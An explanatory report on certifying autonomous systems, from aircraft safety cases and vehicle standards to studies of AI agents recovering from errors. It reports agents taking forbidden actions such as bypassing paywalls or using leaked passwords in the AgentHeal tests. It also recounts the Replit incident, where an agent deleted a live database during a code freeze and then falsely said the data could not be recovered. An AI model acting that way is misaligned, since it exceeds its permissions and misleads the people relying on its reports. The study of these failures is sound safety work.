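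A safety case works better for novel systems, because reviewers can challenge each step of its argument. But a developer can argue towards a conclusion it has already reached, so the method depends on reviewers who are willing to reject a weak case. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air pipe, a danger that the aircraft's safety case should have identified. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who compiled the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The contractor left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the reviewers still accepted the case.

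Authorities license pilots on their training and performance, because nobody can inspect a pilot's brain for design errors. An American private pilot normally needs at least 40 hours of flying, must pass a written exam and a flight test with simulated emergencies, and earns wider privileges with experience. Advocates of licence-style certification would examine an autonomous system the same way, starting it on easy tasks and extending its licence as its record grew. This is attractive when the possible failures cannot all be listed in advance, because an examiner can set emergencies that the developer has never seen.

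A pilot's flight test can be short because the examiner assumes a lot about people. Someone who lands well after an engine failure will almost certainly also recognize a runway in the rain, but a learned system might not. If the system handled all 50 surprise emergencies in a test, its chance of failing the next one could still be nearly 6%, even if that one came from the same mix. A simulator could test it on thousands more, but the results would be only as reliable as the simulator's model. Wrongly passing a system would also matter more than wrongly passing a pilot, because a licence covers one person, while every aircraft in a fleet would carry the same flawed software.

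### A failure manager for a pilotless cargo aircraft

The European Union's ASCOS project tried a new way of certifying changes that affect several parts of aviation at once. *WP4 Final Report* (Roelen, van der Geest and colleagues, 2015) describes the method's 11 stages, from defining the change to monitoring it in service. The project tested the early stages on four examples, including an automatic failure manager for a pilotless cargo aircraft. *ASCOS certification case study* (Delaigue, Heckmann and colleagues, 2015) works through that example in detail. The aircraft was hypothetical and the exercise stopped at the design, so no authority issued a certificate. The case study still shows more of the reasoning than manufacturers usually publish.

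The aircraft is about the size of an Airbus A320 and flies among ordinary traffic, with its pilot in a ground station. Extra sensors and cameras detect what a pilot on board would see or feel, such as smoke or vibration. The failure manager has two layers. Each aircraft system handles faults that affect only itself, for example by ignoring one bad altimeter. A central function sets priorities when two repairs conflict and makes decisions the captain would normally make, such as whether to divert.

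The pilot has less say as urgency grows. In an emergency such as an engine fire, the failure manager acts at once and the pilot is only a backup. If a less urgent fault needs action, the failure manager usually waits for the pilot to confirm. The pilot can take full control at any time, as long as the radio link works.

Delaigue and colleagues' design relies largely on the remote pilot to handle unexpected events. They first say that the system cannot manage such an event automatically because nobody can anticipate it. They then allow that if onboard sensors detect its effects, the system can stabilize the aircraft while the pilot works out what has happened. If the sensors detect nothing, the pilot has to deal with the event by hand.

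#### The claims

The argument starts from the claim that the failure manager contributes to acceptably safe operations. "Acceptably safe" means no worse than equivalent flights with pilots on board. Five further claims support it:

1. The specification is safe.
2. The logical design satisfies the specification and is realistic.
3. The implementation is complete and correct.
4. The transition into service is safe.
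5. Monitoring will continue to show that the system is safe in use.

The case study develops only claims 1 and 2. For claim 1, the team had to show that it had identified the hazards, that a working failure manager would handle faults as well as a pilot, and that the aircraft could tolerate a failure of the failure manager itself. The team described nine normal scenarios and nine abnormal ones, such as extreme weather or a mistake by the remote pilot. In another 54 scenarios, the failure manager stopped, gave wrong commands, reacted to a fault that did not exist, or switched itself on and off. Those 54 differed in the phase of flight, whether anything detected the problem, and in many cases whether the remote pilot could take control.

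From the scenarios came 18 hazards. The team was meant to grade each by its worst effect on the aircraft, the remote pilot or air traffic control, and then set a permitted probability and a development level. Five of them were:

| Hazard | Severity | Permitted probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure manager lost, remote pilot takes over | Major | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Control link lost, failure manager in control | Major | 10⁻⁵ | C |
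| Missed approach | Major | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Collision avoidance lost | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Failure manager and remote pilot's control both lost | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A |

A missed approach has no safety effect on the aircraft, but the team graded it as major because controllers may have to move other traffic out of the way. An analysis confined to the aircraft would not have included this effect.

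The table rates loss of the failure manager as major only because a remote pilot can take over. Without a pilot, the same loss would be catastrophic, and its permitted probability would be 10,000 times lower.

Even with a pilot, the calculated risk depends on failures being independent and promptly detected. If the link and the failure manager each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰, well within the target. But if a failure of the manager could go unnoticed for 100 hours, the chance of losing the link while the manager was down would reach 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target.

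Delaigue and colleagues give an example of how the independence could fail. The aircraft's flight management system calculates a wrong trajectory. The failure manager detects the problem and hands over to the remote pilot, but the pilot's display and air traffic control both use the same trajectory. A fault tree might have met the 10⁻⁷ target for total loss of separation by allowing the aircraft 10⁻⁶ and assuming that controllers would miss one case in ten. Multiplying those two figures is invalid if the aircraft, the pilot and the controllers all rely on the same wrong data.

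#### The evidence and the gaps

The team rests both claims mainly on existing standards, including EASA's rules for large aeroplanes and ARP4754A, an industry standard for developing aircraft systems. It even supports the claim that the evidence is trustworthy by citing the use of approved standards. This safety case is therefore largely a compliance argument presented in a new structure. The next step is a certification plan, in which the applicant and the authority agree which rules apply and what evidence will satisfy them. The draft plan left several topics for later negotiation, including the extent of testing, the workload in the ground station, protection against hacking and approval of the ground station's software.

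Nobody built the failure manager, so no test results or service hours support any of the claims. The central requirement, that it perform as well as the pilot it replaces, has no numerical target. Setting one would be hard, since the FAA does not think anyone can yet estimate the probability of crew error.

Some of the unresolved problems concern people and organizations. Engineers can assign a development level to software, but Delaigue and colleagues found no recognized equivalent for the remote pilot's procedures, although the gradings depend on the pilot as the backup. It was also unclear who should own an argument that spans the manufacturer, the operator and air traffic control, so they suggest a standing group with members from all three. They found it very difficult to make a case for the failure manager alone, because so much of the argument consists of assumptions about the rest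 of a new aircraft. Their tables are also inconsistent in places. For example, they grade departure from the flight plan as minor in one table and major in another.

In a companion study, also titled *ASCOS certification case study*, van der Geest, Post and colleagues (2015) examine a system that would automatically recover an airliner from loss of control, but whose manoeuvres might slightly increase the risk of hitting another aircraft. They ask whether an authority may accept that risk in exchange for fewer loss-of-control accidents, and which authority would decide, but neither study answers these questions.

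In the project's own assessment, Roelen and colleagues conclude that the method could be worthwhile where rules state the required performance but not how to achieve it. They found that the extra argument brought little or no benefit where rules prescribe the means, as the rules for aircraft systems mostly did. That result is fair for an ordinary flight computer but less reassuring for a learned system, because the prescribed means were not written for one.

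### Machine learning in the aviation rules

EASA has since started to fill that gap. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sorts applications into three levels: assisting a person, working in a team with a person, and advanced automation. The detailed guidance covers only the first two. EASA asks developers to define the operational design domain, show that their data represent it, assess how well the model performs on new inputs, and reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as monitoring. EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal is also limited to assistance and teamwork, so it would not cover a learned failure manager that had to act when nobody could respond.

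The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a work plan with no regulatory force. It distinguishes learned AI, which developers freeze before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. The FAA intends to start with lower-risk uses and extend its methods as it gains experience. One of the roadmap's principles is to avoid personifying AI and to treat it as a tool for which people remain responsible. This principle fits poorly with the idea of licensing software as if it were a pilot.

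The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint standard (ARP6983 in America, ED-324 in Europe). The standard, still a draft at the end of 2025, adds steps for managing data, training a model and verifying the result to the development process that aircraft makers already follow. Once authorities accept such a standard, developers of frozen models, which don't change in service, will have a dedicated way to show compliance. Developers of software that keeps learning after a fault, like the network NASA flew on the F-15, will still need another method.

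Until general rules exist, applicants have to negotiate with the authority to get a new system approved. The FAA records its agreements on novel features in issue papers, and EASA uses certification review items for the same purpose. Outsiders often cannot see what the authority accepted or why.

NASA approves its own spacecraft. Its software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2D (2022), apply to autonomous control software when a mistake in it could cause harm. Such software must start and restart in a known safe state, respond to abnormal conditions in time to prevent a hazard, and be able to put the system into a safe state. No single software event may set off a hazard. These requirements are sensible for any recovery function, but they depend on engineers knowing which states are safe. Engineers can be wrong about this, as the designers of the Boeing 777's sensor unit presumably were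 when they thought it was safe after a restart.

### The EHang EH216-S

China has certified a passenger aircraft that flies without a pilot on board. The EH216-S, made by EHang in Guangzhou, has 16 propellers and carries two passengers, who have no flight controls. The Civil Aviation Administration of China approved the design by granting a type certificate on 13 October 2023. Ordinary airworthiness rules did not fit the aircraft, so the authority wrote special conditions for it. These cover the usual subjects, such as structure, propulsion and flight performance, as well as the data link and the ground control station.

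The aircraft flies a route loaded in advance, while staff in a ground centre monitor it and can intervene, for example by ordering it to land. China therefore certified an automated aircraft together with its link and control station. In March 2025 the authority gave operating certificates to two companies, which planned to begin with sightseeing flights. Short trips over known ground keep the operational design domain narrow, and a landing place is always fairly close.

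Ground staff can stop further take-offs, talk to passengers and keep other traffic away, but they can do little about a fault that upsets the aircraft within a second or two. The onboard computers and spare propellers must handle that. The safety assessment and test reports behind the certificate are not public, so outsiders cannot check, for example, what the authority assumed about losing the link at the same moment as an onboard fault. ASCOS graded that combination as catastrophic if it left nothing in control.

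### Unknown hazards on the road

Road vehicles have a standard written specifically for hazards that occur when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with what it calls the safety of the intended functionality, which includes perception errors and foreseeable misuse by drivers. Faults belong to a separate standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

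| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Keep testing that they stay safe | Improve the system or restrict its use |
| Unknown | Learn about them where useful | Search for them, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |

The developer searches for unknown hazards with simulation, randomized tests and long drives on real roads. Once a hazardous scenario is known, engineers can change the software or exclude those conditions from the operational design domain. Because the search could continue indefinitely, the developer stops when the evidence indicates that the remaining risk is below a target set beforehand, and then monitors vehicles in use for hazards it missed.

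One way to judge how much remains unseen is the Good–Turing estimate, which comes from statistics and is not specific to cars. If a fleet has logged N independent unusual events, and f₁ kinds of event have occurred exactly once, the probability that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly

f₁ / N.

With 10,000 events and 40 kinds seen only once, about one event in 250 will be of a new kind. This estimate helps in deciding whether to continue the search, but it does not measure how dangerous the new events will be, and it fails if the fleet moves to a city with different traffic.

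UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a full safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It gives long lists of topics that the safety case must address or justify leaving out, including sensor faults, maintenance, pedestrians who behave strangely, and what happens after a crash, but it sets no pass mark for braking or perception. The developer must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show a claim to be wrong. For instance, if the safety case claims that the car detects pedestrians lying in the road, each one it misses in service is evidence against that claim. An independent assessor reviews whether the safety case conforms to the standard.

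The lists help developers avoid omissions, and the indicators help them correct the safety case after approval. However, the standard is voluntary unless a regulator adopts it, and the developer chooses how much risk is acceptable. A conforming safety case is evidence of a thorough argument, but its conclusion can still be wrong.

IEEE 7009 (2024) covers only fail-safe design, but it applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous systems of any kind. Developers who follow it must show how well their system fails safely. It is most useful when the system has a safe state it can enter.

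### When a car has to stop by itself

The rules for automated cars generally require a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends with the vehicle stopped in as safe a place as it can reach. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h, with a driver in the seat who may look away from the road. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a request. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to stop after at least ten seconds, or sooner if the failure is severe. It turns on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s².

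At 130 km/h, a car that kept its speed for those ten seconds would travel about 360 metres, and stopping would take another 160. The automation therefore has to keep working for more than half a kilometre after it requests help. Although the law requires a fail-safe outcome, steering, braking and perception must be fail-operational until the car stops.

For vehicles with no driver, EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires the automated system to carry out the manoeuvre itself when it detects a serious failure or reaches the edge of its operational design domain. The vehicle may set off again only after self-checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause has gone.

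Germany's 2021 law adds a technical supervisor, a person who can watch remotely, approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, or shut the system down. The supervisor does not have to monitor each vehicle continuously. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must enter a minimal-risk state.

Stopping when the link fails is a reasonable rule for a single car. But if the mobile network fails, the rule could stop every car in a fleet at once, as Waymo's requests for confirmation stopped many of its cars in San Francisco. The ASCOS aircraft, by contrast, has to keep flying when the link fails.

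### Approvals with nobody to help

Most approvals of "driverless" or "pilotless" systems still rely on a person in the safety argument, but place that person in a control room. The EH216-S and vehicles under the German law are examples. California also requires a link between a driverless test car and a remote operator. A rule that the FAA proposed in August 2025 for small and medium drones would reduce that person's role further. Drones flying beyond anyone's sight would not need a pilot with manual controls, but their operators would still need flight coordinators who could intervene, and the rule would not cover passenger flights.

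Authorities approve a few systems on the assumption that no human will act, at least for a time. Emergency autoland has to work from activation until the aircraft stops even if the pilot is unconscious, though it needs controllers to clear the traffic. A minimal risk manoeuvre must succeed without a response from the driver or the supervisor.

The clearest case is a system that destroys a rocket if it goes off course. Range officers traditionally sent the destruct command by radio. Since February 2017, SpaceX has flown Falcon 9 rockets with an onboard system that makes the decision itself by comparing the rocket's position and speed with limits fixed before launch. For launches whose debris could do the most harm, American rules require the onboard part of such a system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Demonstrating this through whole-system trials alone would take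 about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure, so manufacturers rely on redundancy, analysis and component tests.

An authority can approve this system without a human backup because its task is limited. The system monitors a few quantities and has one response, which works regardless of why the rocket went off course. Once it has acted, nothing on board has to keep working. This response is not available when the rocket carries passengers.

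## AI agents: measurements of self-recovery

An AI agent works out its responses while it is running, unlike the system that destroys a stray rocket, which has one response that engineers chose before launch. The agent is a program built around a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. The program gives the model a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a database. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. The record of these steps is called a trace.

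This loop lets an agent recover from faults that nobody planned for, because an unexpected result becomes input to the next decision. But the same model that made a mistake usually has to detect it.

### Ways of recovering

An agent can retry a failed action, which works when a server was briefly busy. It can reflect, meaning the model writes a critique of its last steps and uses it to choose the next one. It can also roll back to a saved state or reach the goal by another route. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) survey these methods in *Agent System Operations* and sort them by when they act.

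| Stage | Methods |
|---|---|
| Before the agent acts | Clarify the task, check the plan, restrict the available tools |
| While it acts | Replan after each result, critique and correct, block invalid actions, run several attempts and choose one |
| After an attempt | Roll back and run again, store what went wrong for next time, revise the standing instructions |

Each recovery method has limits. Retrying a payment can charge the customer twice if the first attempt went through. Reflection does not help with a mistake the model fails to recognize. Rolling back a database does not undo an email that has already been sent.

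An agent's mistake can be harder to detect than to correct. Wang and colleagues describe a scheduling agent told to keep a medical appointment until it has confirmed a new one. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every call to the booking system succeeds, so a monitor that checks for error messages misses the mistake. Similarly, a gyroscope stuck at zero passes a limit check because zero is within the allowed range.

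### Errors that agents made by themselves

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) measures how often agents recover without help. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 errors from 1,259 traces of agents doing ordinary computer work, such as browsing and editing spreadsheets. None of the errors were injected, so the dataset is not limited to faults that somebody anticipated. In one trace, an agent searching for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognized the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

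Two language models first marked the errors independently. They recorded where each error began, where the agent first showed that it had recognized the error, and what observable state would prove that it was resolved. Three graduate students then checked every entry. Where the models disagreed, the students reread the whole trace and discussed it until they agreed. The students could see the models' labels, which may have influenced them. They may also have missed errors that both models overlooked, because they did not reread the whole trace when the models agreed.

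The desktop traces come from three models attempting largely the same tasks, and the web traces come from a fourth. All four date from 2025 or early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger models. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Model and setting | Runs | Errors | Recovered | Recovery rate | Unresolved errors per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 268 | 45.6% | 105 |
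| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 226 | 65.9% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 165 | 60.9% | 31 |
| All desktop runs | 986 | 1,202 | 659 | 54.8% | 55 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 66 | 32.8% | 49 |

Kimi K2.5 recovered from a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it left fewer unresolved because it made fewer errors. Choosing between the two by recovery rate alone would therefore favor the model that leaves more errors unresolved. The low web figure may understate recovery, because those traces came without screenshots and the annotators had less evidence that an error had gone away.

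Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though one desktop recovery took 78. Even two steps may be too many, depending on what the agent does in them. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the annotators found no point at which the agent recognized its error. An agent might switch back and forth between two product pages, learning nothing new, and then choose the right product anyway. A certifier has little reason to expect an agent that recovers without detecting its error to do so again.

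The models also tended to recover on different tasks. Duan and colleagues looked at tasks on which all three desktop models made errors and at least one model resolved all of its own. Just one of the three did so on 52.9% of those tasks, and all three did on 7.8%. A second model might therefore recover some runs that the first cannot, but nobody tested handing a run from one model to another.

### After the first recovery

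Duan and colleagues next asked whether recovering once helps an agent later in the same run. They paired each recovered error with every later error in its trace, which gave 613 pairs. Agents recovered from the later error in 76.0% of cases when the two errors were of the same type, and in 47.5% when they were of different types. They suggest that the agent reuses what worked before.

The comparison does not establish this, although it may be true. If an agent has already resolved one kind of error, that kind is probably easier for it, whether or not it learned anything. The first recovery also did not prevent the agent from making the same kind of mistake again. Long runs with many errors dominate the count, since a run with ten recovered errors in succession contributes 45 pairs. There is no sign of a benefit for errors of a different type, because their 47.5% recovery rate is slightly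 below the 51.7% rate for the whole dataset.

Recovering from errors is also different from finishing the job:

| Errors resolved in the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Agents that resolved only some of their errors did no better than those that resolved none, which suggests that one unresolved error is often enough to make a task fail. Task difficulty probably explains part of this pattern, since harder tasks would cause both unresolved errors and failure. Even when agents resolved every recorded error, 40% of runs failed.

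If about half of errors resolve themselves, a supervisor that interrupts after every error will often do so unnecessarily. Duan and colleagues therefore trained a predictor that reads the goal and up to five recent steps and estimates whether an error will remain unresolved. It caught between 59% and 75% of the errors that remained unresolved, depending on the model, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. Most of the methods they compared it with caught fewer.

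The predictor behind these figures was given the location of each error, but a real supervisor would have to find the error first. If it found 80% of the errors that mattered and the predictor caught 75% of those, only 60% would trigger help. The lowest figure, for Kimi K2.5, is based on only 18 unresolved errors, a count inferred from the published scores. Duan and colleagues did not test whether intervening would have improved the outcome.

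### When there is nothing to recover

Some faults lie outside the agent, and retrying does not fix them. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 855 tasks that require web pages. Most of these pages were unavailable for a lasting reason, such as deletion, a paywall, a login screen or a server that stayed down.

Most of the tasks take place in an artificial web, where each request comes in three versions. In the first, the page opens normally. In the second, the page is blocked but a legitimate substitute exists elsewhere, such as in a web archive. In the third, the page is blocked and no legitimate substitute exists, though there may be look-alikes with similar titles. In this third version, the agent must give no answer, correctly explain what blocked it, and ask the user for help if only the user can remove the barrier. Each distinct version of a document contains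 a different answer, so Liu and colleagues can tell which one an agent used, whatever the agent reports.

| Model | Success, no barrier | Success, barrier | Found a legitimate substitute | Honest report when none existed | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 95.6% | 55.8% | 48.7% | 78.2% | 7.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79.9% | 56.9% | 27.6% | 88.0% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.9% | 57.8% | 52.0% | 68.4% | 11.0% |
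| MiniMax-3.1-Flash | 99.1% | 27.1% | 42.7% | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| Average of all 13 | 89.4% | 43.7% | 35.2% | 58.0% | 11.0% |

MiniMax-3.1-Flash scored highest of the 13 models on tasks without obstacles, but it had the worst record of honest reporting when recovery was impossible. A certifier who tested only normal operation would have missed this problem.

The combined score for blocked pages hides differences in how agents behave. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash score within a point of each other, but Claude Haiku 5.5 mostly stops and reports the barrier, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash finds substitutes nearly twice as often and breaks more rules. For some uses, the right choice would be an agent that never looked for a substitute and always reported the barrier correctly. It would score 50%, which is better than the average, because half of the blocked tasks have no solution.

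Some of the 42% of unsolvable tasks without an honest report ended in false answers, but an agent also failed if it gave the wrong reason, broke a rule or used up its 60 steps. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged more than 37 steps on these tasks, compared with fewer than ten for GPT-6.1-Sol.

The rules forbade actions such as getting around paywalls, using leaked passwords and disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Liu and colleagues did not give agents these rules in the main test, because they expect an agent to respect the restrictions that websites signal. When they added the rules and a reporting checklist to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's instructions, its rate of honest reporting rose from 68.4% to 82.7%, but it still broke a rule in about one run in twelve.

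The artificial web is harder than the real one in some ways, because its search engine ranks the look-alikes highly. On barriers recorded from real websites, average success rose to 63.4%, but the share of runs with a forbidden action also rose, to 17.7%. Most of the models are small or inexpensive, so the averages do not describe the strongest current agents. One of the 13 models tested also did part of the grading, though it agreed with human experts on more than 95% of a sample.

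### A proposed law of recovery

Certifiers would need far fewer trials if recovery followed a simple formula. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose one for agents whose tool calls fail. They first combine success and cost in an efficiency score,

ES = RR / (1 + λC),

where RR is the share of runs that succeed, C is the cost of a run on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. The law is then

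ERR ≈ (1 − ES) / (1 − γ).

Expected recovery regret (ERR) is the extra loss an agent incurs compared with the best possible way of recovering. The loss counts unresolved failures and the text the model had to process, and γ gives later steps less weight. With the settings used, λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the law predicts a regret of 10 × (1 − ES).

One study tested five methods on four sets of tool-use tasks, using openly available models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and 200 runs for each combination.

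| Recovery method | Success rate | ES | Predicted regret | Reported regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 0.312 | 6.88 | 7.17 |
| ToolBench | 61.5% | 0.504 | 4.96 | 5.02 |
| ToolReflect | 69.9% | 0.577 | 4.23 | 4.31 |
| CRITIC | 78.7% | 0.661 | 3.39 | 3.45 |
| FORTIFY | 94.7% | 0.814 | 1.86 | 1.87 |

The close match between the reported regrets and the law's predictions is hard to reconcile with the paper's own definitions. Nobody knows the best possible method, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu measure regret against the best of the methods they tested. On any set of tasks, that method must have zero regret, because it is compared with itself. The law predicts zero regret only for an agent that always succeeds at no cost. Yet the lowest regret in the table is 1.87, almost exactly what the law predicts. The reported numbers may be total losses, or they may use some other reference, but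 they do not fit the stated definition.

The derivation also has a gap. It replaces the share of failures, 1 − RR, with 1 − ES on the grounds that the difference is small. For FORTIFY, 1 − RR is 0.053 and 1 − ES is 0.186, three and a half times as large. The derivation also contains an unknown constant, which the paper absorbs into the scale without measuring it, and its stated assumption that loss is proportional to 1 − ES is very nearly the conclusion.

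Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that the shared reference may account for some of the close fit, and that they have not tested the law on the leading commercial models. They also expect it to fail when tools change their behaviour, when retries cost almost nothing, or when a recovery permanently changes the agent's surroundings. In their own stress test, it failed once rare, very expensive recoveries dominated the average, and those are the outcomes a certifier most needs to predict. The finding that methods which succeed more often at lower cost lose less still stands, but it was never in doubt.

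### Why a recovery rate is not coverage

In a safety assessment, coverage is the probability that a system detects a fault that could cause harm and recovers from it correctly. Duan and colleagues did not grade the errors in ReInBench by harm, so its 54.8% can't be treated as the agents' coverage. Many of the errors may be harmless, such as typing an airport code into the wrong box, but nobody has counted how many.

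A recovery rate averaged over all errors can hide whether an agent recovers from the dangerous ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors, of which 990 are harmless and ten delete somebody's files. If it recovers from 545 of the harmless errors and none of the deletions, its recovery rate is 54.5%. If it also recovers from all ten deletions, the rate rises by only one percentage point, to 55.5%.

Duan and colleagues also judged each recovery locally, by whether the agent had removed the error or stopped it from obstructing the task. An agent that sent a confidential file to the wrong person and then to the right one could count as having recovered. The recovery rate can also understate how well agents did, since about a fifth of the runs with no recovered errors still completed their tasks.

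Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment that distinguishes getting the right result from getting it safely. In one of its workflows, an agent reads a refund policy and two order records, then updates the order the customer asked about. In the faulty runs, the team altered one of the agent's decisions, for example by making it choose the other order. Every update leaves a permanent audit record, so an agent that changes the wrong order can correct it afterwards but cannot remove the change from the record.

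| Setting | Correct final result | No unsafe operation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Repair after a failed final check | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Detection during the run added | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| Location of the first wrong step added | 100.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Repairing errors at the end of a run corrected nearly every result but made no run safer. Testing only the final state would have given a 99% success rate for a system that did something unsafe half the time. Safety improved only when a monitor could interrupt the agent before the mistake spread. In the 12 runs that remained unsafe, the agent took the irreversible action before the monitor's next check. A car's braking monitor fails in the same way if it allows too little time for delays.

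The monitor detected all 72 faulty runs and raised no false alarms in the 24 clean ones. This is weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere, because the team created the faults itself and the 96 runs were 32 tasks repeated three times. Even if the 24 clean runs were independent, the true false alarm rate could still be nearly 12%. The contrast between the two kinds of success is more reliable because it depends on the permanent record, not on the quality of the monitor.

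### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent when the agent deleted data from his live production database. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback worked, although the agent had claimed that it was impossible and that all versions of the database were gone.

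The agent's false report that recovery was impossible was a separate failure from the deletion. The rollback worked, but Lemkin might have given up on the data if he had believed the agent. AgentHeal tests for the opposite mistake, in which an agent fails to admit that recovery is impossible. The agent's claim was checkable, because a description of the rollback feature quoted by The Stack said that it covered database changes.

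The agent also produced explanations when Lemkin questioned it. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying it had violated explicit instructions and "panicked instead of thinking". Such a statement is more generated text and is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune reports that the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback systems and worked on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Better rollback helps after a mistake only if somebody knows it is available. Separating the databases can prevent such a deletion, because an agent confined to the development copy cannot delete the live data even if it ignores a freeze.

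## AI agents: which certification methods carry over

Replit could keep its coding agent away from live data because the agent could write software without it. An agent that repairs live systems needs access to them, so its designers have to find other ways to limit the damage it can do.

A hypothetical online shop has 400 servers. No engineer is on duty between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., and an AI agent responds to alarms. It can read logs, change settings, move files and restart machines. At 2 a.m. an alarm warns that the disk holding the orders database will be full by 6 a.m., which will stop the shop from taking orders. The agent could delete old files, move the database to a larger disk, or switch to a standby copy on another machine.

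### Listing what could go wrong

The servers' own faults, such as full disks, expired security certificates and broken power supplies, are fairly easy to list, and the company can tell from its records how often they happen. The agent's faults are harder to list. Wang and colleagues sort them into eight groups, four within one agent (reasoning, action, memory and security) and four between agents that work together (task specification, orchestration, communication and termination). The groups make a useful checklist, but they are too broad for a failure analysis, because a faulty action could be a mistyped command that does nothing or a valid command that wipes the wrong disk.

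An agent has too many possible sequences of actions to check one by one. With 40 kinds of command, a ten-step repair has about 10¹⁶ possible sequences, even before counting which server or file each command affects.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) points out that an argument working through a list of hazards also needs evidence that the list is complete. Developers who cannot supply that evidence should acknowledge the gap and give it special attention. The gap is large for a language model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, whereas aircraft engineers specify a system's behaviour before building it.

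The harmful effects are much easier to list. The shop could lose orders, expose customers' data, go offline or run up a large bill. Functional hazard assessment starts from effects like these, so it carries over with little change. Engineers can ask what would prevent each effect, whatever leads the agent to cause it.

### Stopping halfway

Suppose the agent moves the database while the shop stays open, switching servers to the new copy one at a time. At 3 a.m., with 200 servers switched, the agent stops. Half the servers now record orders in the old database and half in the new one, so the shop may sell the same last item twice. At 20 orders a minute, staff arriving at 7 a.m. would find 4,800 orders divided between the two databases. If the agent had done nothing, the shop would have closed at 6 a.m. and lost 1,200 orders before staff arrived.

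A better sequence makes stopping less harmful:

1. Copy the database while the shop stays open.
2. Close the shop for a few minutes and copy the latest orders.
3. Check that the two copies match.
4. Switch all the servers to the new copy, then reopen the shop.

If the agent stops during step 1, the shop stays open. If it stops later, the shop is closed but its data are intact, and a simple timer could switch the servers back to the old copy and reopen the shop. The end of each step is a checkpoint, a known state from which the agent or another program can continue or go back. Checkpoints carry over well from spacecraft and aircraft, but for an AI agent, engineers have to design a safe state for each kind of repair.

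The agent also needs enough time to finish a step or reverse it. If s is the longest time the step could take, u is the time needed to undo it and T is the time left, the agent should start only when

s + u ≤ T.

If moving the database could take 90 minutes and undoing the move could take 30, the move must start by 4 a.m. This resembles the braking calculation for a car, except that engineers know much less about how long an unfamiliar repair will take.

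Wang and colleagues report that agents sometimes stop too early and sometimes fail to stop at all, for instance by endlessly delegating work to other agents. A time limit stops endless work, but it could also interrupt a repair when stopping would do the most harm. The limit should therefore take effect at the next checkpoint or trigger the timer's rollback to the old copy.

### Undoing a repair

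An agent's freedom to take an action should depend more on whether anyone can reverse it than on how often it goes wrong.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a web server | No, but the harm is limited to requests in progress | Allow, a few servers at a time |
| Change a setting | Yes, with a record of the old value | Save the old value first |
| Switch to the standby database | Partly, since the standby may lack the latest orders | Allow if the standby is up to date |
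| Delete old files | Only with a working backup | Move the files, and let staff delete them |
| Email customers | No | Prepare a draft for staff |
| Send data outside the company | No | Block |

If the agent moves files instead of deleting them, it can undo the action. In this case it would have to move them to another disk, because moving them within the full disk frees no space.

An agent's mistakes can also become harder to undo over time. If the agent saves a copy of the database at 2 a.m. and damages the original at 2:05, restoring the copy right away loses five minutes of orders. If nobody notices until 7 a.m., restoring it loses five hours of orders, or 6,000. The backup might also not work, so staff need to practise restoring it.

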